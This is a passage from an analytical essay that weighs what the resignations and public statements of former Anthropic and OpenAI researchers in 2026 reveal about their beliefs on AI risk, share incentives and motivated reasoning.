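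He addressed the replacement excuse in posts reproduced in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), asking researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to "call for different conditions". In asking this, he did not dispute that the work would continue without any one of them. A researcher can believe that her resignation would achieve nothing and still ask for better conditions, especially if her colleagues ask too.

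Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes and that people at Anthropic had, but this difference may partly reflect when he worked at each company. He spent only the last four months of his three years in the industry at Anthropic, and those months included the summer's hacking incidents. Staff at OpenAI may also have become more worried during that time, after he had left. Free Press Journal reported that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Williams has evidently thought about the stakes, though one employee can't represent OpenAI.

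Coxon may also have missed worries that his colleagues did not voice. Will DePue, who worked with him at OpenAI, remembers him as a "normal researcher", and Coxon was not known there as especially vocal about safety. If Coxon could worry about superintelligence without drawing attention, his colleagues could too.

His decision to give up his Anthropic shares is better evidence of what he believed in September than of what he had believed before. He told Axios that employees had to stay for six months before their stock vested, and he left two months short of that. With a hypothetical $2 million grant vesting evenly over four years, staying two more months would have brought him $250,000. Someone who mainly wanted to make money would have waited. He kept his OpenAI shares, so he still had a financial interest in the industry.

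### Sharma, Hitzig and the pressure on values

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research and left in February 2026. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, which reproduces his letter to colleagues, he writes that people at the company constantly faced pressures "to set aside what matters most". He gives no example of such a pressure or of a wrong decision. He says he saw the same difficulty in himself and in society at large, and praises his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions and stand up for what is good. The letter doesn't make clear whether the company often gave in to these pressures or usually resisted them.

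The Decoder interpreted Sharma as suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, which goes beyond the quoted passage. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* complained that his post was vague and joked that perhaps his shares had just vested.

But he may have had specific complaints. In a footnote, Sharma says he wrote about the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one about strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He would like to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevent it. Those documents would be better evidence than the letter, because he wrote them while he still worked at Anthropic and was trying to change it. The company could let him publish them with any sensitive details removed.

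Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes her New York Times essay, in which she describes a "slow realization" that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

Dennis Gioia similarly told his friends when he joined Ford that he could change business more effectively from the inside. The belief is hard to test because an employee can see each setback as proof that the company needs her. Hitzig gave up the belief because of what she saw of OpenAI's priorities, without having to change her mind about how dangerous AI was.

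People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. This concern was also much less dramatic than extinction. Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, but by February 2026 he was defending it as a way to keep access free. He has a point, since many users can't or won't pay. Still, one employee could see the change as a broken commitment and another as a reasonable adjustment.

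Of these four people, only Zarkesh clearly says that his earlier reasoning was motivated. Coxon describes a failed expectation about governments, Hitzig describes a company that changed, and Sharma describes how hard it is to act on one's values, none of which requires self-deception. So there is little support so far for the prediction that people who leave will describe their old beliefs as motivated.

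### Agreement from people who stayed

Many of Coxon's former colleagues said he was right about the danger. In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger quote messages from a group chat among Anthropic workers. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote, and another thought it was good that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google reacted similarly. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

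The word "all" may cover only the people in that chat, who could be more worried than their colleagues. But the messages support Coxon's claim that he was only saying in public what researchers said in private, which is why he rejects the label of whistleblower. Hubinger and Marks shared his fears and kept their jobs. Coxon seems to disagree with those who stayed about what a person can achieve by staying, not about the danger, so a resignation is weaker evidence of someone's estimate of the risk than it appears.

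Anthropic's answer to its critics, which a spokesperson repeated to Nolan, is the "race to the top." According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh objects that this can't work well without trust, because Anthropic's example has less influence on labs it has little trust or communication with.

Each side may be right about a different kind of safety measure. Amodei says rivals copy Anthropic's practices when they keep losing recruits over them, and that can happen even if the companies dislike each other. An agreement to slow down would require more trust. Zarkesh points out that even with outside evaluators there will be ambiguities and judgment calls, so each lab will have to trust the others to respect the spirit of the deal. He also expects reasonable arguments against almost any way of setting the pace, so Anthropic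 might find it hard to tell whether it was rejecting a proposal because of its flaws or because of its effect on the company's lead.

Other former employees talk more about their colleagues than about their own reasoning. Three of them and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most early employees had come from the AI safety community. This fits the prediction that fast hiring shifts the average belief among staff, although early employees of any company often say it was better when it was small.

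Steven Adler used to do safety research at OpenAI, but he too criticizes Anthropic. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. They may hold this view without thinking Anthropic is careless, since anyone who expects the first superintelligent AI to be fatal would name whichever lab seemed closest to building it.

### Remembering a belief after giving it up

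Few departing staff describe their former beliefs in public. PC Gamer names three others who had recently left Anthropic (Harsh Mehta, Behnam Neyshabur and Dylan Scandinaro), all of whom seemed to be staying in or around the industry. People who change employers within an industry may still think well of the employer they left.

In a hypothetical example, 200 people leave a lab and 20 of them think its work is unacceptable. Ten of them publish a criticism, while only four of the other 180 publish a defense. Ten of the 14 public accounts, or 71 percent, are critical, although only 10 percent of those who left are critics. A lack of public defenses is therefore weak evidence that former staff have turned against a lab.

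The accounts may not be independent either. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, and later wrote that "we may not survive this", referring to AI companies' race to build superhuman machines. He and Coxon had been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They may have reached their conclusions separately, but their leaving the same company within a few weeks of each other is weaker evidence if they already knew each other.

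Unvested shares also affect who leaves. An employee who resigns with $10 million in unvested shares gives up far more than a newcomer who reaches the same conclusion. The critics who resign may therefore be people who have less at stake or whose judgment depends least on money. If so, their accounts would be weak evidence of how shares affect the colleagues who stay.

Even a candid person may misremember what she used to think. After deciding that the work was wrong, she might remember vague unease as a clear early doubt, or make her old reasons sound weaker than they were. Zarkesh could have made either mistake. Coxon's account has some outside support, since a friend remembers arguing with him about pretraining and a colleague remembers him as typical. But both gave these recollections after he became famous, and they can confirm what he did more easily than what he expected from governments.

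The wish to justify leaving could make a person's criticism harsher over time. Zarkesh says he became much more convinced of some of his reservations after he quit. This could be because he was defending his decision or because he was learning things he could not have learned inside. His praise for Anthropic, like Coxon's, is some evidence against the first explanation, because people who only wanted to defend their resignations would have had little reason to offer it. The praise is not conclusive, though, because Zarkesh was trying to persuade former colleagues, who would probably have stopped reading an essay that attacked them on every point.

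People may also be more willing to admit to biases that make them look better. Zarkesh attributes his motivated reasoning to altruism and to an identity built on doing good. He may well be right, but these motives are easier to admit than wanting the shares to go up. Former employees' accounts are therefore a poor test of the prediction that confidence rises with share value.

A lab could learn more from people who leave for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a sick parent or a partner's job in another city, than from people who resign in protest, because they have no decision about the lab to defend. If many of them also come to see their old reasoning as motivated, being outside the company probably changes people's views. If their views stay much the same, the people who resigned in protest may be remembering their old beliefs in a way that suits their decision, or they may have had doubts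 that their colleagues did not have.
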